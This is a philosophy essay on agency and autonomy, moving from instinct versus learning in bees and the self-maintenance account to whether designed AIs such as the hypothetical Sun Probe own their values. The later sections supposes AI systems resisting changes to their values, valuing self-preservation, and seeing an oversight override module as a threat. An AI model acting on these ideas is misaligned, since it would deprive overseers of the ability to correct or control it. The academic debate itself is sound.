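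In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske starts with his own trip to the kitchen, which he made because he wanted a drink and thought there was beer in the fridge. But a biologist could explain how nerve impulses made his muscles contract, and then his reasons seem to play no part in causing his movements. Dretske solves this by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause starts a process, and a structuring cause explains why the trigger has that effect and not another.

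Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference between triggering and structuring explanations with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The triggering explanation is that the heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. A structuring explanation would tell us why someone connected a thermostat to the garage door. Perhaps they wanted to cool the house or let the dog out, or did it as a joke. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

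Dretske's theory applies this distinction to learning:

1. An animal has an inner state *C* that occurs when a certain condition *F* is present. In his terms, *C* indicates *F*. A rat, for example, has a state that indicates that a light is on.
2. At first, *C* doesn't cause any particular movement *M*. Then the rat happens to press a lever while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
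3. After enough rewards, *C* starts to cause *M*, so the rat presses when the light comes on.
4. *C* came to control the lever-pressing because it indicated the light. It now has the function of indicating the light, so it represents the light and can misrepresent it.

In step 4, what *C* indicates is a structuring cause of the rat's behaviour. The nerve impulses still trigger each press, but they do so because of what *C* indicated during training. Dretske regards *C* as a simple belief. A thermostat's metal strip also controls the heating because of what it indicates, but an engineer noticed that correlation and used it, whereas the rat's connection formed through its own experience.

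Instinct fails this test because the animal inherited the connection between *C* and *M* rather than acquiring it through its own experience. Butlin mentions one of Dretske's examples, the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something in the plant must track the season, but it is hard to believe the plant changes colour because it thinks summer has come. Dretske told Dennett that he didn't think there could be any innate beliefs.

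### An old scent and a new one

When a honeybee smells alarm pheromone for the first time, the pheromone produces an inner state that triggers her to push out her sting. The connection between the state and the movement exists because bees with it defended their nests better in the past. It doesn't depend on her own experience, and she would respond the same way if every earlier alarm had been false.

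Suppose an experimenter repeatedly gives another bee a puff of lemon scent, followed by a mild electric shock that makes her push out her sting. Eventually, she pushes it out as soon as she smells lemon. She has this response because her inner state indicated lemon, and lemon reliably came before a shock. If the shocks had come at random, she wouldn't have learned the response.

| Question | Alarm pheromone | Lemon scent |
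|---|---|---|
| What triggers the movement? | The state that the scent produces | The state that the scent produces |
| Why does that state have this effect? | Selection on earlier generations | The bee's own training |
| Does the state mean something, for Millikan? | Yes | Yes, because the ability to learn has a function |
| Does its meaning explain the movement, for Dretske? | No | Yes |
| Is there a sharp difference, for Dennett? | No | No |

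Unlike the rat, whose food depends on what it does, the bee in the lemon case gets a shock whatever she does. Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's theory covers this kind of learning too, but such learning limits what the bee can learn. Her training explains why lemon makes her push out her sting, but her tendency to respond that way to threats is still instinct.

Suppose both bees later sting a mammal and die, one because of alarm pheromone and the other because the animal smells of lemon. On Dretske's theory, only the second bee attacked because of what her inner state meant, although the movements and the deaths are the same. For Millikan, both bees' states represented a threat and both attacks had a purpose. This is enough for representation, but it doesn't settle whether either bee was an agent. Dennett would let us attribute a belief about danger to either bee if doing so helps us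 predict her behavior.

It is strange that so much depends on whether a connection formed before or after the bee hatched. Dennett argues that evolution also works by trial and error, so if learning can give a state its meaning during one life, selection should be able to do the same over many generations. Dretske can reply that he wants to explain why this particular bee behaves as she does. He sides with Sober, who holds that selection explains why a population consists of bees with a certain trait, not why any one of them has it. If Sober is wrong, Dretske's case for treating instinct differently from learning is much weaker.

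Fodor also objected that Dretske needs a point at which learning ends. During training, the bee's state is still acquiring its meaning, so it can't yet be wrong. But any cut-off seems arbitrary. If lemon comes without a shock on the sixth trial, the bee may have made a mistake, or she may just have learned that lemon isn't always followed by a shock.

Instinct may also involve more representation than Dretske allows. Todd Ganson argues in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* that even a state that links one input to one output can function as a representation. One can test this by changing the information the state carries without changing what it causes. If you regularly released alarm pheromone when no enemy was near, bees might keep attacking as before, but this would no longer protect the nest. So although the behaviour is innate, its success depends on the information.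 This is a good reason to think the alarm state represents danger, though not that the bee has a belief in the ordinary sense.

Instinct and learning aren't sharply distinct. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* recounts how disputes over the distinction reshaped the study of animal behaviour in the 20th century. A real bee's readiness to sting probably depends on both her genes and her experience, so the two bees are idealised cases.

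Butlin objects instead that Dretske's theory is too permissive. An image classifier can learn to label pictures of pandas because its inner states indicate pandas, yet it doesn't seem to have any goals. Butlin would therefore require the system to learn from the consequences of its outputs. The lemon bee may fail this stricter test, because nothing she did in training affected what happened next. A bee that learned that threatening a dummy makes it retreat would do better, although she would have to apply that lesson to a fatal sting.

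Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality through learning, but couldn't have it at the moment of its creation. (He later wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because whatever a system learns isn't artificial.) Sun Probe begins its dive before it has learned anything, so although its makers describe it as wanting to collect data, Dretske would have to deny that this desire explains why it set off. It might learn a good deal during the next three days, but a probe that had learned about the Sun before leaving could more plausibly be said to act on its beliefs.

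## Whether an agent must act to preserve itself

Learning might give Sun Probe beliefs of its own, but on one influential view, the self-maintenance account, it would still lack goals of its own. This account holds that agents are systems whose activity keeps them in existence, and that this activity is the source of their norms (the standards by which what they do succeeds or fails). A bacterium, for example, has to keep finding food or it will fall apart, so things can go well or badly for it whatever anyone else wants. An ordinary robot doesn't maintain itself in this way, which would explain why it has no goals of its own. But the account makes self-sacrifice puzzling, because an animal that destroys itself also destroys the source of its norms.

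### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions for being an agent and apply them to some simple cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
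| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To be an individual, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help. You could call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only because it suits you to group them. A cell produces the membrane that encloses it, and the membrane keeps the cell's chemistry going. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that some individuals must be of this kind, because if every individual needed an observer to pick it out, each observer would need another observer, without end.

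The second condition, asymmetry, is harder to define. It can't mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can it mean that the agent has more influence on what happens at every moment. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way, except for a split second at the start. But the diver changed the conditions of her interaction with the world by jumping. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as

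$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

where *S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions *Q*. The third equation breaks the symmetry. For some period *T*, the agent's own state changes *p*, which is a part of those conditions. The diver has solid ground under her feet until her muscles end that.

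Once the exploding ant's body wall starts to split, she probably can't correct what happens, just as a diver can't stop falling after jumping. The rupture can still be her action, as long as she brought it about and it was directed at something.

Direction matters because a movement can come from a person without succeeding or failing at anything, as Parkinson's tremors do. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity either, but a bacterium can fail to reach food. On the self-maintenance account, this counts as failure because the bacterium will break down without food, not because an observer wants it to eat.

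In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that depend on each other and would die out if separated. It must also adjust its interaction with its surroundings in a way that helps maintain some of those processes. Ordinary robots meet neither condition. Even a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger doesn't qualify, because somebody can recharge it a year after its battery runs flat, whereas a starved animal decays.

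The definition doesn't require an agent to be alive, so it is looser than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary suggests. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that other self-sustaining networks, such as a set of habits, might qualify. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2025) uses this tradition to argue that groups and combinations of humans and machines can be autonomous agents. So Sun Probe's lack of a metabolism doesn't rule it out as an agent, but it still has trouble meeting the definition because its one project does nothing to sustain it.

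### The octopus objection

Chanet and Eubelen (2019), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents?*, argue that an autonomous system doesn't have to maintain itself and can even act against its own maintenance. ("Autonomous" here means that a system acts by norms of its own, not that it can examine its goals.) One of their examples is the octopus mother, who cares for her eggs while she starves. The objection goes roughly like this:

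1. On the self-maintenance account, an agent's norms come from what keeps it in existence.
2. Brooding follows a norm, since the mother can do it well or badly.
3. Brooding doesn't keep her in existence.
4. So either she isn't acting as an agent when she broods, or the norm comes from somewhere else.

A defender of the self-preservation requirement could accept that a brooding octopus isn't acting as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency relative to a particular interaction, so an octopus could be an agent when she hides from a shark but not when she cleans her eggs. That would put brooding in the same category as Parkinson's tremors, which is hard to believe when brooding is so organised and persistent. The same objection applies to a honeybee that steers towards a bear.

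Another defence is that an agent may respond to a tension or imbalance that doesn't directly threaten its existence. Perhaps dirty eggs disturb a mother octopus, and cleaning them relieves the disturbance. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, but they add that correcting the imbalance prevents more direct threats later. The octopus's cleaning protects her eggs but does nothing to prevent her death.

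Chanet and Eubelen reply to a further objection, that the octopus's genes simply drive her to sacrifice herself, so there is no norm of hers to explain. They argue that if this were true, the value of brooding would come from the history of her species, and the self-maintenance account would still be wrong about where norms come from. They add that complex behaviour rarely corresponds neatly to particular genes, and that claims about optimal reproductive strategies often lack data. They conclude that her sacrifice is an activity with its own norm and not merely the output of a genetic program.

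Their first answer is the better one. On the second, Wodinsky's gland experiments suggest that a fairly simple switch controls the behaviour, however many genes are involved. But that doesn't show that the octopus is merely driven, since hormones also affect hunger, and a hungry animal is still looking for food.

### Where else the norm could come from

The most obvious fix is to base the norm on evolutionary history, using Millikan's idea of proper function. The function of brooding is then to hatch eggs, and the function of a sting is to defend the nest, whether or not the individual survives.

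Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013), agree that an account based on an organism's internal stability needs evolutionary biology to complement it. But they don't think evolution gives a bacterium norms. They distinguish a norm from a disposition with the example of Manolo, a heavy smoker who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. When his doctor warns him about his lungs, he stops. He still has the urge, but a norm holds it back. Nothing similar seems to happen in a bacterium, which just does what it is disposed to do.

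Heras-Escribano and colleagues also draw on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2. He gives the right answers up to 1,000, then says that 1,000 + 2 is 1,004 and insists that he is following the same rule. If whatever seems right to him is right, he can't make a mistake, so there is no rule. They conclude that norms need a community whose members can correct each other.

This is convincing for rules that someone has to understand, but not for every kind of success and failure. The jumping spider in Burge's example misses its prey whether or not anyone corrects it, and an octopus whose eggs die has failed at brooding. Self-sacrifice needs only this simpler kind of standard.

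Repairing the account by appealing to evolution raises a different problem. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted an agent's norms to come from its current organisation, so that they would belong to the agent itself. If a bee's norms can come from a history of selection instead, it is less obvious why a robot's can't come from a history of design.

A second repair treats the colony as the agent. In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) apply the three conditions to groups and doubt that a flock of birds qualifies. Three rules are enough to simulate a flock: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' speed and direction, and stay near the centre. A flock exists if and only if the birds follow these rules, so it has no way to adjust itself when something threatens it.

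An ant or bee colony does much better, because it raises new members, recognises outsiders by chemical markers, and responds to changes in its food supply and temperature. When intruders attack, workers die to stop them, which Stapleton and Froese compare to what some white blood cells do in our bodies. On this view, the worker's death is no longer a counterexample, because it helps to maintain the colony, and the worker's own norms are subordinate to the colony's. Stapleton and Froese also mention cells that destroy themselves when the body triggers them to, and ask whether the body has in effect taken over the cell's agency.

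But a colony is less unified than a body. When ants move to a new nest, the colony moves only because each ant walks there. Stapleton and Froese think a colony and its members can both be agents to some degree, so you don't have to choose between them. They add that an agent can suspend its own norms for a while, as a lizard does when it plays dead until a cat loses interest. But a bee that stings a bear can't return to her own norms for long, because she soon dies. The bigger problem is that octopus mothers don't live in colonies, so appealing to the colony can't explain their case.

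A third option is to look for norms in habits. A habit can sustain itself, since each repetition makes the next one more likely, and it can harm the animal while doing so. Manolo's smoking is an example. Barandiaran and colleagues see this as a promising route to artificial agency, because a robot might have habits to maintain even if it has no metabolism. But a habit needs repetition, so this option may fit an octopus that cleans her eggs many times better than a honeybee, which normally stings a mammal only once.

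Chanet and Eubelen are dissatisfied with habits as a source of norms for another reason. They ask how Di Paolo's claim that habits are never bad for themselves fits with boredom or disgust at one's own behaviour. They propose that norms come from activities, which involve both the animal and its surroundings. They cite the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wrote that conduct such as defending a territory or raising young has its own goal, phases and end, and isn't just a way of staying alive.

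This describes the octopus and the bee well, but it may not exclude the torpedo, whose run also has a goal, phases and an end. Excluding it requires adding that the activity must belong to an individual with a life of its own, and self-maintenance is a good explanation of what that means. So perhaps self-maintenance makes something an individual without determining everything it aims at. The octopus kept herself alive for years before she laid her eggs, which could make her something that has goals, even though one of them leads to her death.

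### Whose goal is it?

If a worker's goals needn't serve her own survival, we need another way to tell whether they are hers or belong to something else that benefits from them. Samir Okasha suggests a useful condition in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks it makes sense to treat something as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", which in biology means that its traits work together towards one end, normally the organism's fitness. Organisms usually meet this condition, while genes and groups do so less reliably.

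A honeybee's wings and gut help keep her alive, but using her barbed sting kills her. These traits would conflict if her only goal were to survive, but they fit together well if her goal is the reproduction of her relatives. This unity of purpose supports treating her as an agent whose goal lies beyond her own survival.

The same reasoning partly supports the colony, since a worker's relatives reproduce through it. But workers in some species can lay their own eggs, so what helps a worker's offspring may not help the colony. A completely sterile worker's interests differ much less from the colony's, so it may be a mistake to ask whether her attack serves her goal or the colony's. It can serve both, just as a soldier can share his army's aim.

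The gene is a weaker candidate for the agent. A gene that makes workers defend the nest may spread because of that defence, but it doesn't steer anything towards a bear. Something can benefit from an act without pursuing it, as octopus eggs benefit from brooding while doing nothing themselves.

A cricket infected by a hairworm jumps into water, which helps the worm, while most of the cricket's other traits help the cricket itself survive and reproduce. Its behaviour now serves two conflicting ends, so it has lost its unity of purpose. This gives us a reason to deny that the jump serves a goal of the cricket's own, even if the cricket controls its legs. By contrast, if a dying *Temnothorax* worker protects her relatives by leaving the nest, her departure serves the same end as the work she did all her life.

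Unity of purpose in this sense concerns fitness, not what an animal wants or represents. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) lists in its subtitle three ways to understand the goals we attribute to organisms: as objective facts, as an anthropomorphic bias or as a valuable heuristic. If attributing goals is only a heuristic, the cricket and the ant still differ in how selection shaped their behaviour, but not in any goal they have.

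The test also doesn't transfer easily to machines. Sun Probe has no offspring or relatives, but its skills and values all serve to collect data. This gives it a kind of unity of purpose, but its makers arranged that unity, so unity alone can't show that the purpose is the probe's own.

### Self-preservation and mortality as tests for machines

Some philosophers would still use self-preservation, or something close to it, to identify genuine agency in machines. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, lists five features of a digital agent:

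- self-preservation, "the baseline drive to track and protect operational continuity"
- the ability to start actions without a prompt
- psychological continuity over time
- some responsiveness to reasons
- a stable personality

As a functionalist, she defines mental states by what they do, not by what they are made of. In her view, a machine values its own preservation if it pursues goals in a way that requires it to keep running, even if it doesn't fear death. She thinks current language models already meet this condition to some extent.

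She reasons that a system with long-term goals has to track whether it will still be there to achieve them. But this supports only a limited kind of self-preservation. Sun Probe needs to survive only for the three days it takes to collect its data, an octopus mother only until her eggs hatch, and a bee only until it reaches the bear. If the test requires an agent to protect itself for as long as its goal requires, these cases might pass. If it requires a drive to survive that outranks other goals, it excludes all of them, along with the soldier who falls on the grenade.

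Even the limited version may be too demanding for minimal agency. Many of the *Trigona* bees in the felt flag experiment kept biting their target without trying to avoid the forceps, and they gave no sign of tracking their own continuity. Sekatskaya doesn't treat agency as all or nothing, so she could say that the bees have some agency. But then a machine that is indifferent to its own survival could have some too.

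Preserving yourself is different from preserving your goals. Sekatskaya's argument covers both, because a retrained system may no longer pursue its earlier goals. But a self-sacrificing machine could treat the two very differently. Sun Probe, for example, might resist changes to its values because its goal is to complete the dive.

We also have reason not to use self-preservation to decide which machines deserve moral consideration. A being can have an interest in avoiding pain, or in what happens to others, without having much interest in its own survival. A brooding octopus, for example, has stopped feeding herself, but if she can suffer, hurting her is still bad for her.

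Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, proposes mortality instead. You can copy an ordinary computer program to another machine, and the hardware is built to suppress small random fluctuations that would corrupt it. In what Kiefer calls mortal computation, the physical process and the thinking are inseparable, so the software dies with the hardware. Living things also use their internal fluctuations to generate action. Kiefer argues that real desires require this, and that digital systems therefore have none.

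This test doesn't exclude the animals, as a strict self-preservation test would. A bee is mortal in Kiefer's sense whether she flees or attacks. He also says the essence of agency is not a drive to preserve oneself no matter what, at least if "self" is defined narrowly. A program that strongly resisted deletion would fail his test, because the test depends on how the program works, not on what it tries to do.

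Some of the theories of motivation that he draws on fit self-sacrifice less easily. One of them says that agents seek "empowerment", which is a measure of how much control their actions give them over what happens next:

$$I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

*A* is now the agent's action and *S* the state that results. *H(S)* measures how varied the possible results are, and *H(S | A)* measures how uncertain the result remains once we know the action. Suppose an animal can make four equally likely moves, each to a different place. Then *H(S)* is 2 bits and *H(S | A)* is 0, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If it dies, it can't act, so its empowerment is 0.

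An agent that sought only to keep its empowerment high would avoid a fatal sting. Kiefer notes that active inference, a related theory, also gives the agent preferred states. If a bee's preferred states include an intact nest, a fatal attack may make sense. But then she sacrifices herself because of that preference, and her mortality explains only why the attack kills her.

Whether desire requires mortality depends largely on whether functionalism is true. If a digital system could have states that play the same role as a bee's motivation, Sekatskaya would have no reason to deny that they are desires. Kiefer treats fire as a very simple form of life and says that agency extends roughly as far as life does, so his view counts even fire as an agent. But although a fire sustains itself, it doesn't correct its course towards anything, so it isn't an agent even in the minimal sense.

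Whether a machine can sacrifice itself at all depends partly on whether it can die. A honeybee can't copy its mind, but if Sun Probe sent a complete copy of its mind back to Earth before it dived, and the copy could carry on in a new spacecraft, the probe might lose little more than its body.

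## Designed willingness to die and ownership of one's values

Suppose Sun Probe sends no copy of itself back to Earth, so its dive is fatal. Schwitzgebel and Garza stipulate that Sun Probe has a conscious mind with roughly human abilities. If we grant this and set aside the doubts that Dretske and the self-maintenance account raise, Sun Probe guides its own dive and acts on what it believes and wants, so it has minimal and intentional agency. It is still unclear whether it has autonomous agency, and whether the values that send it into the Sun are its own.

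### Four cases

Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss Sun Probe alongside three other imaginary beings:

- The Cow at the End of the Universe comes from a novel by Douglas Adams. It walks up to a restaurant table, introduces itself as the dish of the day and offers to kill itself so that the diners can have steak. When a horrified customer named Arthur orders a green salad instead, it takes offence. His friends point out that the cows he usually eats never consented.
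- Robo-Jeeves is a robot butler who would die to prevent a 1 percent chance of your death, or burn off his legs to make you smile. He also agrees with your political views, whatever they are.
- Disposable Comrade is an AI soldier with a sense of humour, loved ones and plans for after the war. But its unchangeable programming makes it sacrifice itself to spare a human soldier even a small risk. It is proud of this and calls it honour and duty.

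You could complain that the being in these cases lacks autonomy, so its sacrifice isn't fully its own, or that its maker did something wrong. Neither complaint implies the other. An accident that is nobody's fault could reduce a being's autonomy, and parents could wrong a child by having it for a selfish reason even if the child grew up with a very independent mind.

### Self-respect

Schwitzgebel and Garza object that the cow values its own life less than a meal for people who are only its equals. They blame its makers for this, though they don't claim that the makers had a duty to give it a longer and happier life in a meadow. They propose the Self-Respect Design Policy, under which the makers of an AI that merits the same moral consideration as a human being should design it to appreciate its own value and moral status.

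Robo-Jeeves has a similar problem because all his desires depend on his owner's. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must have the same preferences. If the owner suddenly dies, Jeeves must reorganise everything he wants, whereas the owner could mourn Jeeves and carry on.

Disposable Comrade looks more like the human soldier who falls on a grenade, but it would die to prevent much smaller risks. It would throw itself in front of a truck that has only a 5 percent chance of killing a human. If it did this every time, 20 AI soldiers would die, on average, for each human they saved. That makes sense only if a human life is worth far more than an AI soldier's, and by stipulation it isn't.

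Sun Probe is harder to criticise in this way. It doesn't put any particular person's wishes above its own life, and a human scientist might also think the mission worth dying for. The case would be different if the mission were to test the temperature of a can of soda. Schwitzgebel and Garza even see something beautiful in a being whose whole body suits its purpose. They suspect that the problem is where its desires came from.

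### Sun Probe and Second Probe

They isolate the effect of history by comparing Sun Probe with Second Probe, a near-duplicate that starts life as a robot child with loving robot parents and childish values. Second Probe becomes a solar scientist without anyone brainwashing or reprogramming it. When it launches itself at the Sun, it may match Sun Probe in everything except its memories, and it feels just as free.

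Schwitzgebel and Garza think the difference between the probes' pasts matters because Second Probe had time to weigh competing views of the world and see how others live. They claim only that Sun Probe's freedom and responsibility are impaired, not that it has none. Sun Probe may be just as able as Second Probe to examine its love of the Sun, but it has never done so and has only three days left.

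Under their Value-Openness Design Policy, any AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values would therefore get an extended opportunity to explore and perhaps change them. They call the ability without the opportunity "a teasing half-gift". In *Against the “Value Alignment” of Future Artificial Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel makes the same point about human children. He imagines a button that parents could press so that their child would never abandon their religion, politics or way of life, and says that pressing it would grossly violate the child's autonomy.

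An AI that can change its mind is less useful and more dangerous than one with fixed values, and it might come to hold abhorrent ones. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit this and compare the problem to deciding how far parents should forbid a child to explore Nazi ideas. If the risk is too great, they would rather we built something incapable of pleasure, pain or conscious thought, which would have no claim to moral consideration.

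### The consent module

In Schwitzgebel's short story *Passion of the Sun Probe*, based on this case, the authorities try to solve the problem with a consent procedure. The law requires the makers to give the probe enough fuel to reach an asteroid where it could live instead. Mission control asks the newly woken probe whether it agrees to die. The probe says yes and goes straight back to studying solar flares, and mission control objects that the probe can't have considered the matter properly so quickly.

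When mission control threatens to abort the mission, the probe finally runs a subroutine to estimate how happy it would be living on the asteroid. The estimate is 18.2 times as much happiness as the dive would bring in the long run, with the total passing the dive's after five months. The probe says it still prefers the dive, and mission control accepts this as consent.

A review board worried that the makers might have programmed the probe to obey unethical orders to sacrifice itself, so the board put an override module between the probe's main processors and its thrusters. The probe calls this module "the one real threat to my free choice". It is right in a way, because if mission control activated the module, the module would move the probe's body much as the boy's strings move the legs of Frankfurt's spider.

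But the board also has good reason to distrust the probe's consent. The probe judges its values by those same values, so it would approve of them whether or not its makers had wronged it. The module can't give the probe back a will of its own. Undoing a kidnapped person's brainwashing restores the values they had before, but Sun Probe never had any other values.

One earlier probe did refuse, which suggests that the design leaves some room for a different choice. He has lived on the asteroid for eight years, and he messages Sun Probe, inviting it to join him. Sun Probe deletes the message in disgust and blocks him. The speed of its answer doesn't settle whether it reflected, because a fast machine might do a lot of reflecting in a few seconds. It is more worrying that Sun Probe won't listen to the one individual who knows what the alternative is like.

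### Is endorsement enough?

Harry Frankfurt's account implies that Sun Probe's desire to dive is its own, because Sun Probe wants to have that desire and wants to be moved by it. Philosophers call this kind of account structural, because it depends only on how someone's current attitudes fit together. Frankfurt accepted that it makes no difference how a person came to identify with a desire. Sun Probe and Second Probe have the same attitudes, so by this standard they own their values equally.

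A structural account is attractive in some ways. It fits our practice of crediting a soldier with his sacrifice without first investigating his childhood. It also sensibly implies that if the soldier's accidental copy from the lightning example throws itself on a grenade, the copy acts on values of its own, even though it is only a few seconds old.

Alfred Mele's 1995 thought experiment gives good reason to doubt that endorsing a value is enough to hold it autonomously. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) retells the case. Ann is an industrious graduate student, while Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way. Their dean hypnotises Beth until her psychology matches Ann's in all the relevant respects. Both women now endorse hard work, but only Ann seems to be autonomous.

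Frankfurt's defenders can answer that we sympathize with Beth because of what the dean took from her, whereas nobody took anything from Sun Probe. Petersen (2007) relies on the same distinction in *The ethics of robot servitude*. He thinks it is clearly wrong to give an existing person servile desires against their will, but permissible to create a person who has such desires from the start. Beth's case is evidence that endorsing a value isn't always enough to make it one's own, but it doesn't settle whether endorsement is enough for Sun Probe.

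A historical account needs a test that also works for newly made beings. Bales finds one in Mele's work, where a maker compels a being to have a desire if the being can't, in practice, shed it. People can't shed their desire for food either, but they have many other desires that they can shed or that they acquired in acceptable ways. Michael McKenna, whose view Schwitzgebel and Garza compare with their own, requires instead that people have had an opportunity to assess their values critically.

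These tests can give different results. Suppose Sun Probe would give up the dive after a long conversation with the probe on the asteroid. Then it can shed its desire, which satisfies Mele's test, but it hasn't yet had the opportunity that McKenna requires.

### Arguments from manipulation

Historical accounts assume that an ordinary upbringing can make your values your own. Two well-known arguments against compatibilism challenge this assumption by comparing ordinary people with victims of manipulation. Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and responsible even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens (determinism).

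In Mele's zygote argument, from 2006, a goddess named Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She works out exactly how to assemble a zygote (a fertilised egg) so that it will grow into Ernie, a man who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up, reasons well and does what Diana planned because he judges it best. The argument goes like this:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for what he does.
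2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and anyone else's in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible.

Mele sets out this argument without endorsing it. Derk Pereboom does endorse his own version, in which Professor Plum kills somebody for selfish reasons in four different situations. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to do so when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. Pereboom argues as follows:

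1. Plum isn't responsible in the first situation, although he meets the usual compatibilist conditions, including Frankfurt's.
2. No difference between one situation and the next is large enough to make him responsible.
3. So he isn't responsible in the fourth situation either.
4. The best explanation is that, in all four, causes beyond his control determine what he does.

Some compatibilists reject the second premise and look for a difference between the situations. For example, if neuroscientists are steering Plum's every thought, they may be the ones reasoning, not Plum. McKenna prefers to run the argument in reverse. He says we start out thinking that the ordinary Plum may well be responsible, so if there is no relevant difference, the manipulated Plum may be responsible too.

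Sun Probe most resembles the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life. Those who think Sun Probe owns its values can reply that no human chose their starting values either. Lack of choice alone can't rule out ownership, because then nobody would own any values and we would lose the contrast between Ann and Beth. But humans, unlike Sun Probe, also get many years to revise their values, and the reply doesn't address this difference.

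Mele's argument raises a further problem for Second Probe. Suppose Diana chose its robot parents and its school because she knew exactly where they would lead. It would have the same opportunities to reflect as before, and would still end up in the Sun as she planned. If this planned childhood is good enough, a designer can get everything she wants and still leave her creation with full ownership of its values. If it isn't, ownership must depend on more than a chance to reflect.

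### Designers and blind selection

Steve Petersen doubts that Diana's plan matters merely because it is somebody's plan. In *Designing People to Serve*, he imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can build a person to almost any specification. In the distant future, natural selection might produce people who are born with no taste for tobacco and a strong desire to do art or science. It would be odd to say that they had less autonomy than we do. But the Person-o-Matic could make a molecular duplicate of one of them today. If the duplicate were less autonomous, two otherwise identical people could differ in autonomy just because of how they came into existence.

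Anyone who accepts Mele's verdict on Ann and Beth already thinks that history can make this kind of difference. But a historical account can treat these two people alike, since neither has examined the desires they were born with and both can do so as they grow up. The evolved counterpart of Sun Probe would be a creature with a human-like mind that flew into a fire to save its relatives as soon as it hatched. It would have had no more chance to reflect than Sun Probe did, so it would own its sacrifice no more fully.

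Bales prefers an account on which the designer does make a difference. He thinks that an outside influence on someone's desires impairs their autonomy when it shows a lack of respect for their agency. Physical laws and natural selection can't show respect or disrespect, so they don't impair autonomy in this way. A designer can, but needn't. Bales doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if it turned out that a god had designed him, and he suspects that a maker can preserve a being's autonomy by choosing its goals with its flourishing in mind and leaving it free to decide how to pursue them.

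Pruss (2026) is much stricter. He argues that we make artefacts to serve our purposes, and that making a person for a purpose treats them as a mere means, even if the purpose is for the AI to live its own free life. Taken at face value, this would imply that many parents treat their children as mere means, since they have them partly for company or to carry on the family. But Pruss also objects that a designer controls a digital person's basic purposes, which ordinary parents can't do.

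The answers to three questions, drawn from Frankfurt, McKenna and Bales, vary from case to case.

| Case | Does it endorse its values? | Has it had a chance to assess them? | Did its maker respect its agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Probe | Yes | Hardly | Doubtful |
| Second Probe | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Second Probe with a planned childhood | Yes | Apparently | Doubtful |
| Evolved creature that flies into a fire at birth | Yes | No | It has no maker |

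It is strange for the third question to bear on autonomy. If a disrespectful engineer and a freak accident produced identical probes, then on Bales's account the engineer's probe would have a defect that the other lacked, although neither probe could detect it. The disrespect looks more like a wrong the engineer did than a fact about what the probe can do. Bales can reply that slavery also impairs people's autonomy through their relation to someone else. But a slaveholder keeps interfering with the slave, whereas Sun Probe's makers may do nothing more after launching it.

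### The case for willing servants

Petersen uses the Person-o-Matic to defend creating people with more controversial desires than a love of art. He considers a series of buttons. The first makes a person much like us, which seems no worse than having a child by fertility treatment. Another makes a person who especially enjoys sculpture or mathematics. The next makes someone who likes nothing more than making other people happy, and the last makes someone who takes great joy in clean laundry. At each stage, he asks what could be wrong with pressing the button if pressing the previous one was permissible, and whether it would matter if the person were a robot.

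He isn't defending slavery, which he takes to require forcing someone to work against their will. He also insists that these people could reflect on their desires. Gandhi reasoned himself out of acting on hunger, and someone designed to love doing laundry might likewise reason themselves out of doing it. If they did, it would be wrong to make them continue. If they didn't, and people stopped wearing clothes, we would owe them dirty clothes to wash even though nobody needed the clothes cleaned.

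The Kantian objection is that we would be using such a person merely as a means. Petersen answers that we would also be respecting the person's own ends, just as you respect a shopkeeper's ends when you buy something. In his earlier article, he puts this as a dilemma. If the laundry-lover is capable of autonomy, we respect that autonomy by letting them do what they want. If they aren't, having them do our laundry wrongs them no more than it wrongs a washing machine.

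Schwitzgebel and Garza worry most about a case this dilemma leaves out, in which a being has the capacity for autonomy but no real opportunity to use it. We could wrong such a being by giving it what it wants now, because it might have come to want something else if it had had that opportunity.
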